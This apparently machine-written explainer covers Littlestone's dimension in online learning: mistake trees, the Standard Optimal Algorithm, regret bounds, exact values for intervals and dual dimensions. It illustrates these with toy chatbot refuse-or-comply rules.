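# Littlestone's dimension: what it measures, why it is hard to approximate, and its use in arguments about learning safe behaviour

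## What is learned in online learning, and how are mistakes counted?

Littlestone's dimension measures how hard a set of yes/no rules is to learn when examples arrive one at a time. It belongs to computational learning theory, the part of computer science that studies what a machine can learn from examples and what resources it needs to do so. The dimension is named after Nick Littlestone, who described it in 1988 while at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Theorists have since studied how hard it is to compute, and some researchers have recently used it in arguments about whether language models can learn to behave safely. Both lines of work start from a simple prediction game.

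### The prediction game

Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 14*, introduces online learning with the example of someone who predicts each evening whether it will rain the next day, and then sees whether it does. The forecaster has no separate training period, but tests the current method each day and can then improve it. The days also shouldn't be treated as independent draws from one fixed distribution, since the weather changes with the seasons.

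Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, reduces the situation to a sequence of rounds. In each round:

1. The learner receives an example, also called an instance.
2. The learner predicts its label, 1 for yes or 0 for no.
3. The learner finds out the true label.

A wrong prediction is a mistake, and the learner's aim is to make few of them over the whole sequence, however long it runs.

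The game does not restrict where the examples come from. To get guarantees that hold in every case, theorists imagine an adversary who sees all the learner's earlier predictions and picks each example to cause as many mistakes as possible. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) mentions spam filtering, where such adversaries sometimes exist and the examples may adapt to the learner's behaviour.

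An adversary with complete freedom could make every prediction wrong by waiting for it and then announcing the opposite label. Theorists therefore require the labels to follow a rule from a known set, called the concept class and written C. Each rule, or concept, is a function that gives every instance a label of 0 or 1. In the realizable setting, some concept in C fits every label the learner will see. The learner knows C but not which of its concepts fits the labels.

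The adversary need not choose a concept at the start. It can keep contradicting the learner as long as at least one concept in C agrees with all the labels so far, and pick the "true" concept at the end. Littlestone's analysis covers deterministic learners, which always make the same prediction after the same history. An adversary could work out such a learner's predictions in advance, so choosing the concept late gives it no extra power.

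The mistake bound of a learner A on a concept class C, written M(A, C), is the largest number of mistakes A makes on any sequence of instances, of any length, labelled by any concept in C. Littlestone writes opt(C) for the smallest M(A, C) over all deterministic learners, however slow they are.

A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes, but not when it makes them. As Littlestone points out, the adversary can repeat one easy instance a million times before moving on to instances that the learner does not yet know how to label. A learner that has a mistake bound of five and has already made four mistakes may make the fifth at any later time, or never make it.

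### Learning from random samples

Most of learning theory uses a gentler model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The learner uses a batch of labelled examples to choose a rule, then applies that rule to new examples from the same distribution. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the new examples.

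In the class of thresholds, each concept is a cut-off point on the number line, with the label 1 for every number below the cut-off and 0 for the rest. There are infinitely many cut-offs, yet the class is easy to learn from random samples. Any cut-off that fits the sample must lie between the largest example with label 1 and the smallest with label 0, and random examples soon close in on the true cut-off from both sides. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, that is 74 examples.

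The VC dimension of a class, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, determines how easy the class is to learn in this sense. A class shatters a set of instances if, for every possible way of labelling the set, some concept in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they shatter any single number, since the cut-off can lie above or below it, but no pair, since no cut-off gives the smaller number a 0 and the larger a 1. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

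The Oxford lecture notes *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm* show how a learner with a finite mistake bound M can also learn from random samples. The learner receives random examples, changes its rule only after a mistake, and stops once a rule has survived about (1/ε) ln(M/δ) examples in a row. A bad rule is unlikely to last that long, and the learner can change its rule at most M times, so it stops within about (M/ε) ln(M/δ) examples. The converse fails in general because some classes that can be learned from random samples have no finite mistake bound. Thresholds are the standard example.

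### The halving algorithm

If C is finite, the learner can keep a list of all the concepts that agree with the labels so far. The simplest strategy is to predict with any concept on the list. Each mistake then removes at least that concept, which gives a mistake bound of |C| − 1, where |C| is the number of concepts in C. This guarantee is weak for large classes, since a class of a million concepts allows up to 999,999 mistakes.

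The halving algorithm instead predicts the label that most concepts on the list give to the current instance, breaking ties arbitrarily. It then removes every concept that disagreed with the true label.

This algorithm makes at most log2 |C| mistakes. It predicts by majority vote, so whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the concepts on the list predicted the wrong label and are removed. After M mistakes, the list therefore holds at most |C|/2^M concepts. In the realizable setting the true concept is never removed, so the list always holds at least one concept. Hence 1 ≤ |C|/2^M, so M ≤ log2 |C|. With a million concepts, this guarantees at most 19 mistakes, compared with 999,999 for the simpler strategy.

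However, keeping the list can take a lot of computation. The Oxford notes give the example of disjunctions, which are rules such as "yes if attribute 3 is present or attribute 7 is absent". With n attributes there are 3^n such rules, because each attribute can be included as it is, negated or left out. For 30 attributes, the halving algorithm makes at most 47 mistakes, but it has to take a vote among the rules on a list that starts with about 206 trillion.

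### Where counting concepts fails

The size of a class can also be a poor guide to the number of mistakes. For example, if each concept in a class labels one instance 1 and all others 0, a learner can answer 0 until it makes a mistake. That mistake reveals which instance is labelled 1, so the learner makes no more. With a million instances, the halving bound is 19 mistakes, but the best possible bound is 1.

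When the class is infinite, the halving bound is infinite too and gives no information. The halving algorithm also fails, because half of an infinite list is not defined. But infinite classes differ greatly in how many mistakes they force a learner to make. The class whose functions each single out one instance can still be learned with at most one mistake when there are infinitely many instances, by the same argument as before.

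For thresholds between 0 and 1, by contrast, no learner has a finite mistake bound, as Sutherland and Hu (2025) show in *Online Learning*. The adversary first presents 1/2. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary announces 0, which places the cut-off at 1/2 or lower, and presents 1/4 next. If the learner then predicts 0, the adversary announces 1 and presents 3/8. Each answer halves the interval of possible cut-offs, but the interval always contains infinitely many, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round for as many rounds as it likes. A learner given random examples avoids this problem because they seldom land in the shrinking gap around the true cut-off.

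The VC dimension does not distinguish these two classes either, since it equals 1 for both. It does give a lower limit on mistakes. If C shatters d instances, the adversary can present them one after another and contradict the learner each time, because every labelling of them fits some concept. For a finite class this gives VC dimension ≤ opt(C) ≤ log2 |C|. opt(C) equals the lower limit for the class whose concepts each single out one instance, and the upper limit, n, for a class of 2^n thresholds. Littlestone's dimension equals opt(C) for both finite and infinite classes.

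### Running time, reductions and hypotheses

So far only mistakes have counted, and a learner could take any amount of time over each prediction. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes computational complexity theory as the study of the resources, such as time and memory, needed to solve problems. Theorists classify algorithms by how their running time grows with the size n of the input. Polynomial time means at most n to some fixed power, such as n^2, and is the usual standard for "efficient". Exponential time means something like 2^n. Quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n), lies between the two. For n = 1,024, n^2 is about a million, n^(log n) is about 10^30 (with the logarithm to base 2), and 2^n has 309 digits. A machine running a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to complete the n^(log n) steps. An algorithm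 can be a breakthrough in theory because it runs in quasi-polynomial time and still have little practical use. *waves hazards and guesses* (2016) makes this point about László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which Babai does not expect ever to match existing software.

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B quickly turns any input for A into an input for B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, and if A has no fast algorithm, neither does B. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes reductions in both directions between 3SUM, the problem of whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and 15 to 20 other problems. Either all of these problems have algorithms substantially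 faster than n^2 or none does.

Reductions matter because theorists can rarely prove outright that a problem is hard. Instead, they assume that a well-studied problem A is hard and reduce it to B, which shows that B is hard if the assumption is true. In *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, Manurangsi (2022) uses a reduction from a problem about networks to argue that Littlestone's dimension is hard to estimate. If someone later refutes the assumption, the reduction remains correct but no longer shows that B is hard. B may still be hard for another reason.

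This risk is real. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) acknowledged that nobody could be fully confident of the stronger assumptions, but said computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. These assumptions include the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the hypothesis. This also refutes the strong form, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

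### Language models and human preferences

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on a huge body of text by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. After training, the model can also pick up a task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a user lists a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and adds one without a label, the model will usually supply a sensible label, although its weights have not changed.

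A model that predicts text well may still give rude, useless or dangerous answers, so developers then train it on human preferences. Commonly, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score the chosen answers higher, then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to shift the language model towards answers with high scores. Other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In both cases the model has to generalize from a finite list of human choices to requests for which nobody compared answers. Some of those requests will come from users who write each new prompt after reading the last answer, so the requests are closer to those of Littlestone's adversary than to a random sample.

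## What does Littlestone's dimension measure?

To force mistakes, the adversary announces the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. This determines the labels, so the adversary only has to plan which instances to present. *Agnostic Online learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) describes such a plan as a tree, because each instance can depend on the labels announced so far. The tree has one first instance, two possible second instances (one for each first label), four possible third instances, and so on. Littlestone's dimension is the largest number of rounds for which such a plan can succeed against every learner.

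### Mistake trees and shattering

A mistake tree of depth d is a plan for d rounds. Every node except the leaves at the bottom holds an instance and has two branches, one for the label 0 and one for the label 1. Every path from the root, the single node at the top, to a leaf follows d branches, so it gives a sequence of d instances, each with a label.

Some concept in C must fit all the announced labels, so the adversary can rely on the tree only if, for each of its 2^d paths, C contains a concept that labels all d instances on it as the path does. In that case C shatters the tree. Littlestone's dimension, written Ldim(C), is the depth of the deepest mistake tree that C shatters. If C shatters trees of every depth, the dimension is infinite. A class with a single concept has dimension 0, since no instance can get both labels, and the empty class has dimension −1 by convention.

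Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz use this modern wording in *Agnostic Online Learning*. Littlestone originally attached to each node the set of concepts that fit all the labels on the path to it, and required every set to be non-empty. Both versions give the same dimension.

A concept only has to match the labels along its own path through the tree. Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, draw a tree of depth 3 with a different instance at each of its seven internal nodes and one concept for each of its eight paths. Each concept must have the right labels on the three instances along its path but can label the other four in any way, so the tree fixes only 24 of the 56 labels in the class's full table.

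Littlestone's dimension depends only on which sequences of labelled instances some concept in the class fits. Renaming the instances, or swapping the labels 0 and 1 at any of them, therefore doesn't change it (Campbell, Ibaibarriaga and Reyzin, *Expressivity of Contradiction Graphs*, 2026). For example, if the labels mean "refuse" and "comply", the dimension is the same whichever of the two is 1.

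### The recursion, and a common error

The dimension also has a definition that needs no trees. Any instance x splits C into two parts: C0, the concepts that label x with 0, and C1, the concepts that label it with 1. Then

Ldim(C) ≥ d + 1 exactly when, for some x, Ldim(C0) ≥ d and Ldim(C1) ≥ d.

To see why, suppose first that C shatters a tree of depth d + 1 with x at the root. The subtree below the root's 0-branch has depth d. The concepts that fit the paths through this branch all label x with 0, so C0 shatters that subtree. In the same way, C1 shatters the subtree below the 1-branch. Conversely, if C0 and C1 each shatter a tree of depth d, then C shatters the tree of depth d + 1 formed by joining the two under a new root with x at it.

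For a finite class with at least two concepts, this gives the formula Ldim(C) = 1 + max min(Ldim(C0), Ldim(C1)), where the maximum is over all instances x. A good instance for the adversary leaves a class with high Littlestone dimension whichever label is true. If one label would leave only a single concept, starting with that instance guarantees the adversary at most one mistake.

The tree definition is easy to get slightly wrong. FLT_Proofs' *Littlestone Dimension (Online Paradigm)*, a documentation page for a library of computer-checked proofs in learning theory, describes a version that checks each node separately, requiring only that some concept in C labels the node's instance 1 and some concept labels it 0. Different concepts can then fit different parts of the same path.

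The page gives a counterexample with two concepts, one that labels everything 1 and one that labels everything 0. The two concepts disagree on every instance, so every tree passes the faulty check, which makes the dimension infinite. But neither concept fits a path labelled 1 and then 0. The true dimension is 1, because the first label determines which concept is correct. Like the recursion, the corrected version discards the concepts that disagree with the label at each branch.

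### Why the dimension equals the best mistake bound

Littlestone proved in 1988 that Ldim(C) = opt(C), meaning that the depth of the deepest shattered tree equals the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee. The proof gives a strategy for the adversary that forces at least Ldim(C) mistakes and a strategy for the learner that makes at most Ldim(C).

The adversary takes a shattered tree of depth d = Ldim(C) and presents the instance at its root. After the learner predicts a label, the adversary announces the other one, follows that label's branch, and presents the instance at the next node. After d rounds the learner has made d mistakes and the adversary has reached a leaf. Since C shatters the tree, some concept fits all the announced labels, so the adversary has kept to the rules. This works against every deterministic learner, so opt(C) ≥ Ldim(C). If the dimension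 is infinite, the adversary can pick a tree of any depth, so no learner has a finite mistake bound.

The learner's strategy is the Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA). Like the halving algorithm, it keeps a list V of all the concepts that fit the labels so far. When an instance x arrives, the algorithm does the following:

1. It splits V into V0 and V1, the concepts that label x with 0 and with 1.
2. It predicts 1 if V1 has the larger dimension, and 0 if V0 does or if there is a tie.
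3. When it learns the true label, it keeps only the part with that label.

The halving algorithm would compare the number of concepts in V0 and V1. SOA compares their dimensions.

Suppose V has dimension d. If V0 and V1 both had dimension d, the recursion would give V dimension d + 1, so at least one of them has dimension d − 1 or less. SOA predicts the label of the part with the larger dimension, so a mistake leaves it with the other part and lowers the dimension of its list by at least one. A correct prediction cannot raise the dimension, since removing concepts never creates a new shattered tree. The list starts with dimension Ldim(C). It always contains the true concept, so its dimension never falls below 0. SOA therefore makes at most Ldim(C) mistakes, and opt(C) ≤ Ldim(C).

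Littlestone proved this for finite classes. Ben-David and colleagues state it for every class of finite dimension, including those with infinitely many concepts. Unlike a majority vote, comparing dimensions still works when both parts of the list are infinite. Shalev-Shwartz gives a variant of SOA that shortens its list only after mistakes and has the same mistake bound. "Optimal" refers only to the number of mistakes, and computing two dimensions in every round can take a very long time.

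### Seven requests and eight rules

Suppose a chatbot may receive seven requests, numbered from 1 (the mildest) to 7 (the most severe). There are eight candidate rules. Under rule *a*, the chatbot refuses every request numbered *a* or higher and complies with the rest, so it refuses everything under rule 1 and nothing under rule 8. The learner has to predict "refuse" (1) or "comply" (0) for each request without knowing which rule is correct. Apart from a swap of the two labels, this is a small case of an example in Littlestone's paper.

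The adversary can use a tree with request 4 at the root. If the label is "refuse", rules 1 to 4 remain and the next request is 2. If it is "comply", rules 5 to 8 remain and the next request is 6. The second label leaves two neighbouring rules: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, or 7 and 8. The third request is 1, 3, 5 or 7 respectively, and its label leaves only one of them. For example, the path "comply with 4, refuse 6, comply with 5" leaves only rule 6. Each of the eight paths has a rule that fits it, so the class shatters this tree and has dimension at least 3. The dimension is also at most 3, because the halving algorithm makes at most log2 8 = 3 mistakes on eight rules.

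Running SOA also requires the dimensions of the smaller lists. After any sequence of labels, the remaining rules form an unbroken run, which a new request can cut in two at any point. The adversary does best by cutting near the middle. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, use this to prove that a run of s rules has dimension log2 s, rounded down. One rule has dimension 0, two or three have dimension 1, four to seven have dimension 2, and eight have dimension 3.

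Here is SOA against an adversary who follows the tree, with the dimension of each list in brackets:

| Round | Request | Rules left if "refuse" | Rules left if "comply" | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 to 4 (2) | 5 to 8 (2) | comply | refuse |
| 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 (1) | 3 and 4 (1) | comply | refuse |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | comply | refuse |

All three rounds are ties, so the algorithm predicts "comply" each time, and all three predictions are wrong. After that, only rule 1 is left, and the algorithm makes no more mistakes.

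An adversary who opens with request 6 does worse, because it can force at most two mistakes. The answer "refuse" would leave rules 1 to 6, which have dimension 2, and "comply" would leave rules 7 and 8, which have dimension 1, so SOA predicts "refuse". If this is wrong, the remaining list has dimension 1 and the adversary can force only one more mistake. If it is right, the learner has made no mistake and the remaining list has dimension 2, so the adversary can force at most two.

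The class has VC dimension 1, like other classes of thresholds, because no rule in it assigns refusal to the milder of two requests and compliance to the more severe one.

### Adaptive questions

Formal Learning Theory Kernel's *The PAC–Online Gap* traces the difference between the VC dimension and Littlestone's dimension to the adversary's freedom to choose each instance based on earlier labels. An adversary who works through a shattered set presents the same instances whatever the labels are, so the corresponding mistake tree has the same instance at every node of a given level.

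The tree for the severity rules has different requests on the same level. After "refuse" at request 4, the adversary has to choose request 2 next, because every remaining rule refuses request 6. After "comply", it has to choose a more severe request. No pair of requests can receive all four combinations of labels, so the VC dimension is 1, even though the tree has depth 3.

The gap between Littlestone's dimension and the VC dimension becomes infinite when cut-offs can be any real number. Suppose each rule refuses every request whose severity is at least its cut-off. The adversary can keep halving the interval of possible cut-offs, so no learner has a finite mistake bound. By Littlestone's theorem, Littlestone's dimension is therefore infinite, while the VC dimension is still 1.

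The dimension is infinite only if scores can have unlimited precision. If severity scores run from 0.001 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001, there are 999 scores and 1,000 distinct rules, and the dimension is log2 1,000 rounded down, or 9. A fourth decimal place raises it to 13. The dimension grows slowly, by three or four mistakes with each further digit, but it has no upper limit as precision increases.

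### Why counting concepts can be misleading

A class that shatters a tree of depth d contains at least 2^d concepts. The tree has 2^d paths, and no concept can fit two of them, because any two paths split at some node, where one assigns the label 0 and the other assigns 1 to the same instance. Therefore Ldim(C) ≤ log2 |C|. The severity rules reach this limit, with eight concepts and dimension 3.

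However, the limit can be far too high. One example is the class in which each concept labels one instance 1 and all others 0. Splitting this class on any instance separates a single concept from the rest, and a single concept has dimension 0. By the recursion, the whole class therefore has dimension 1 for any number of concepts greater than one.

In this example only the halving algorithm's guarantee is poor. As Littlestone notes, the algorithm itself makes at most one mistake on the class, since the majority always predicts 0 until few concepts are left. He also gives a class on which the halving algorithm really does make too many mistakes. It has nine concepts and eight instances:

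- Five concepts each label a different one of the first five instances 1 and everything else 0.
- Four concepts label the first five instances 0 and the sixth instance 1, and between them label the last two instances in all four possible ways.

The adversary starts with the sixth instance. Five concepts label it 0 and four label it 1, so the halving algorithm predicts 0. The adversary announces 1, which causes the first mistake and leaves the four concepts that differ on the last two instances. It then forces a mistake on each of those two instances, for a total of three.

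SOA predicts 1 for the sixth instance, because the group of four concepts has dimension 2 and the group of five has only dimension 1. The larger group is easier to learn, but a majority vote can't take that into account because it only counts concepts. SOA makes at most two more mistakes if this prediction is right and at most one more if it is wrong, so the total is at most two either way. Littlestone also checks the other opening instances and finds that SOA never makes more than two mistakes on this class.

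### Exact values for intervals

Theorists know the exact dimension of only a few natural classes. Wolfgang Maass and György Turán found it for rules with one cut-off on a finite scale, where binary search is optimal. In November 2026 Daga and Ramu found it for intervals and unions of intervals, for which theorists had known only how fast the dimension grows. An interval rule labels an unbroken run of points yes and all other points no, like an alarm that goes off only when a reading falls within a certain band. The class also includes the rule that labels every point no.

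An adversary needs at least 4 points to force three mistakes on the class of intervals, 6 points for four, 9 for five, 13 for six and 19 for seven. In general, let P(0), P(1), P(2), ... be the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, ..., in which every term from the sixth onwards is twice the term two places before it. The dimension of the intervals on m points is the largest d for which P(d) ≤ m + 1. Once m is at least 4, doubling m + 1 adds exactly two mistakes, one for each end of the interval.

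For m ≥ 3, Littlestone's dimension for intervals is 2 log2(m + 1) minus an amount that varies between about 1.6 and 2.6. This is close to the estimate of about 2 log2 m mistakes that comes from treating the task as two binary searches, one for each end of the interval. The natural learner predicts no until it sees its first yes, then searches for each end separately. Daga and Ramu show that this learner is not always optimal.

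On seven points, the adversary presents point 4 and announces yes, which is the natural learner's first mistake. The left end of the interval can now be any point from 1 to 4, and the right end any point from 4 to 7. Finding each end is a cut-off problem with four possibilities and dimension 2. The two problems are independent, so their dimensions add, and the adversary can force four more mistakes. The natural learner can therefore be forced to make five mistakes in total, one more than the class's dimension of 4.

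SOA avoids the extra mistake by predicting yes for point 4 at the start. If the prediction is right, the remaining concepts have dimension 4. If it is wrong, the interval is empty or lies entirely to one side of point 4, and the remaining concepts have dimension 3. An optimal learner must therefore sometimes predict yes before it has seen any positive example.

In the worst case, the natural learner makes at most one more mistake than the optimum, and it makes that extra mistake for 50,847 of the sizes below 100,000. Daga and Ramu compared it with an optimal learner of their own on random intervals, with the points in random order. On 4,095 points, an adversary can force 23 mistakes on the natural learner and 22 on the optimal one, but in the random trials the natural learner averaged 8.04 mistakes and the optimal learner 10.96. Littlestone's dimension is a worst-case measure, so a learner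 that achieves it may do worse than a simpler one when no adversary chooses the examples.

Counting concepts also gives too high a value for many sizes, though never by more than one. This first happens at m = 5, where there are 16 intervals (including the empty one), so the counting bound is 4. To force four mistakes, the adversary would have to halve the list exactly in every round. Only points 2 and 4 split the 16 concepts into eight and eight. For either point, the eight intervals that don't contain it have dimension 2, and the adversary would need them to have dimension 3 to force three more mistakes, so the class has dimension 3.

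For rules that say yes on up to j separate intervals, the dimension goes through three stages as the number of points grows. Up to 2j points, every labelling is possible and each point adds one mistake. After that it takes two more points to add a mistake. Once m is at least 4j, doubling m + 1 adds exactly 2j mistakes. The following values are for seven points, the size of the severity example:

| Where the rule says yes | Concepts | VC dimension | Littlestone's dimension | log2 of the number of concepts, rounded down |
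|---|---|---|---|---|
| At exactly one point | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| From some point upward, or nowhere | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| On at most one interval | 29 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| On at most two intervals | 99 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| On at most three intervals | 127 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| On any set of points | 128 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first two classes are almost the same size and have the same VC dimension, but an adversary can force three times as many mistakes on one as on the other. In the last two rows, the three measures agree because the adversary gains nothing from adapting when nearly every labelling is possible.

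Daga and Ramu also verified their formulas for the dimension in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Theorists still have no exact formula for rules that depend on two or more numerical attributes. For boxes, which extend intervals to several attributes, they know the dimension only up to a constant factor.

### Swapping instances and concepts

A table of zeros and ones can represent a concept class, with a row for each instance and a column for each concept. Swapping the rows and columns gives the dual class, and the Littlestone's dimension of the dual class is the dual dimension of the original. In the dual of the severity example, one of the seven requests is hidden, and the learner sees the rules one at a time and predicts whether each rule refuses that request. The seven requests again form an ordered run, so the dual dimension is log2 7 rounded down, or 2, compared with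 3 for the original class.

Littlestone's dimension is a case of what logicians call Shelah's 2-rank, and a theorem of Saharon Shelah implies that a class has finite dimension exactly when its dual does. The older bound on how much the two dimensions can differ is very loose. It relies on threshold sequences, which are lists of instances and concepts that form the same staircase pattern of zeros and ones as the severity rules. Exchanging rows and columns preserves this pattern. A class of dimension D contains a threshold sequence of length at least log2 D, rounded down, and a sequence of length k guarantees a dual dimension of at least log2 k, rounded down. Under these two bounds, D could be doubly exponential in the dual dimension.

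In November 2026 Hatami and Lalov published a much better bound. If the dual dimension is d, then

Ldim(C) ≤ (3/2) · 9^d.

For a dual dimension of 4, the older argument allows a dimension of more than four billion, while the new bound allows at most 9,841. Some exponential growth is unavoidable because the class of all labellings of 2^d points has dimension 2^d and dual dimension d. Only the base of the exponential is still in doubt. For d = 4, this class has dimension 16, so the true maximum is between 16 and 9,841.

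The proof applies the recursion to the dual class. Any concept divides the instances into two groups, those it labels 0 and those it labels 1. If each group on its own gives a class of dual dimension at least t, the whole class has dual dimension at least t + 1. Hatami and Lalov combine this with a lemma that every shattered tree of depth (3^(j+1) + 1)/2 has a path on which the dual dimensions of the instances labelled 0 and those labelled 1 add up to at least j.

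Now suppose a class of dual dimension d shatters a tree deep enough for j = 2d. Neither group on the path can have dual dimension above d, so both have exactly d. But some concept fits the path and therefore separates the two groups, so the whole class has dual dimension at least d + 1. This is a contradiction, so the class shatters no tree of that depth, and the bound follows.

Hatami and Lalov's first version had a weaker bound, in which the exponent grew with the square of d. The mathematician Yuval Filmus gave that version to ChatGPT, which produced the proof of the stronger bound. Hatami and Lalov then checked it and rewrote it in their own notation.

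## What does a finite dimension guarantee when labels are noisy, the learner randomises, or data must stay private?

Littlestone's dimension equals the best mistake bound only under the assumptions of the basic game, where some concept fits every label, the learner is deterministic, and the examples arrive one at a time. A finite dimension still provides guarantees without these assumptions. Finiteness also determines whether a learner can learn from random examples, with no adversary involved, without revealing much about any one of them.

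### Noisy labels

In practice, often no concept in the class C fits every label, because the people who label the examples make errors or the true rule lies outside the class. No learner then has a finite mistake bound, so theorists compare the learner with the best concept in hindsight. The learner's regret after T rounds is the number of mistakes it made minus the number the best concept in C would have made on the same examples. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's error rate eventually comes close to that of the best concept.

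A deterministic learner can't achieve this even on a class of two concepts, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. An adversary who contradicts every prediction forces T mistakes in T rounds. One of the two concepts is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least T/2. Theorists therefore let the learner randomise its predictions and require the adversary to fix each label before seeing the prediction. Regret is then calculated from the expected number of mistakes.

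Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2009 that, under these rules, a learner can keep its regret on a class of dimension d to at most about √(½ d T ln T), and that no learner can guarantee regret below √(dT/8).

The upper bound uses a pool of simulated learners, called experts, that each start with weight 1. In every round, the learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by experts predicting 1. It then multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by a fixed factor less than 1. With N experts, the learner's regret against the best expert over T rounds is at most √(½ T ln N).

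If the class is finite, the concepts themselves can serve as experts. For an infinite class, Ben-David and colleagues use SOA to build a finite pool that includes a match for every concept on the T instances. When the labels come from a concept in C, SOA makes at most d mistakes, so listing the rounds in which it is wrong takes at most d entries and determines all of that concept's labels. The pool has one expert for each possible list. The expert runs SOA, predicts the opposite of SOA's answer in the listed rounds, and treats its own predictions as the true labels. The expert whose list matches SOA's mistakes on a concept therefore makes the same predictions as that concept. There are at most about T^d lists, so ln N is at most about d ln T.

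For an infinite class of dimension 3, the bound is 113 extra mistakes in 1,200 rounds, or about 9 per 100. In 120,000 rounds it is 1,451, or about 1.2 per 100. The eight severity rules from the chatbot example also have dimension 3, but using the rules themselves as experts lowers the bound for 1,200 rounds to 35.

For the lower bound, the adversary takes a shattered tree of depth d and divides the game into d blocks of k = T/d rounds. It presents the same instance throughout a block and picks the labels by coin flips, so every learner is wrong half the time on average. One label usually comes up more often, and the adversary follows that label's branch to the next instance. Some concept agrees with the majority label in every block. On average, this concept makes at least √(k/8) fewer mistakes than the learner in each block, and so at least √(dT/8) fewer over the whole game.

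The two bounds differed by a factor that grew with √(ln T). Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) removed this factor in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* by proving that the best possible regret is of order √(dT). This guarantee is uninformative when T is smaller than d, because √(dT) is then larger than T, the number of rounds.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, showed that the best possible regret is of order √(kd) + d, where d is the Littlestone dimension and k, the number of mistakes that the best concept makes, replaces the number of rounds. A few wrong labels therefore add little regret, even in a very long game.

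Random errors are easier to deal with than adversarial ones. Suppose that one concept in C is correct, but each label is independently wrong with probability at most γ < 1/2. Ben-David and colleagues show that, for a finite class, a learner can keep its expected number of mistakes, counted against the correct labels, to at most ln |C| / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))), however long the game lasts. For the eight severity rules with a quarter of the labels wrong, this is fewer than 16 expected mistakes, even over 10,000 rounds with about 2,500 wrong labels. For infinite classes, d ln T replaces ln |C| in the bound, and for some of these classes any learner's number of mistakes must grow with log T.

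### Randomised learners

Random predictions can also help when some concept fits every label, but they reduce the expected number of mistakes by at most half. If the adversary follows a random path through a shattered tree of depth d, every learner is wrong in half of the d rounds on average. The best expected mistake bound therefore lies between d/2 and d.

Filmus and colleagues found the exact value of the smallest expected number of mistakes that a randomised learner can guarantee when some concept in C fits all the labels. They call this value the randomised Littlestone dimension. It is defined using trees whose paths may have different lengths. A random walk starts at the root of a tree and takes either branch with probability 1/2 until it reaches a leaf. The randomised dimension is half the largest expected length of this walk over all trees that C shatters.

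For example, suppose a chatbot should refuse exactly one of three requests, which gives three candidate rules. The ordinary dimension is 1. The adversary's best tree starts with request 1. The label "refuse" leaves one rule, so that path ends. The label "comply" leaves two rules, and request 2 distinguishes them. A random walk down this tree has length 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected length is 1.5, and the randomised dimension is half that, 0.75.

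A learner can achieve this value by predicting "refuse" for request 1 with probability 1/4. If the true label is "refuse", the learner makes 3/4 of a mistake on average on this request and no more mistakes after it. If the true label is "comply", the learner makes 1/4 of a mistake on average on this request, and choosing between the two remaining rules with a fair coin flip adds 1/2, which also gives a total of 3/4.

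With n requests instead of three, the randomised dimension is 1 − 1/2^(n−1). For seven requests it is 63/64, so randomising barely helps. On the eight severity rules, randomising halves the bound from 3 to 1.5, which is the largest possible reduction.

An adversary doesn't need a very long game to reach these values. For example, if the best expected mistake bound is 1,000, a theorem by Filmus and colleagues implies that the adversary can force at least 763 expected mistakes in little more than 2,000 rounds.

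### Examples known in advance

A learner sometimes knows in advance which examples it will have to label, as when a company has a stored list of requests to sort. In transductive online learning, the adversary reveals the whole sequence of unlabelled instances at the start, and the learner then predicts the labels one by one as before.

*Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settled the 30-year-old question of how much it can help a learner to see the unlabelled points in advance. The adversary can still force a number of mistakes of order √d on every class of dimension d, and for every d there is a class on which the learner makes no more than that. On other classes, such as the class of all labellings of d points, seeing the points in advance does not reduce the number of mistakes.

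The benefit comes from what the learner knows. Making the adversary commit to a sequence does not by itself help a deterministic learner, because the adversary can work out the learner's predictions in advance.

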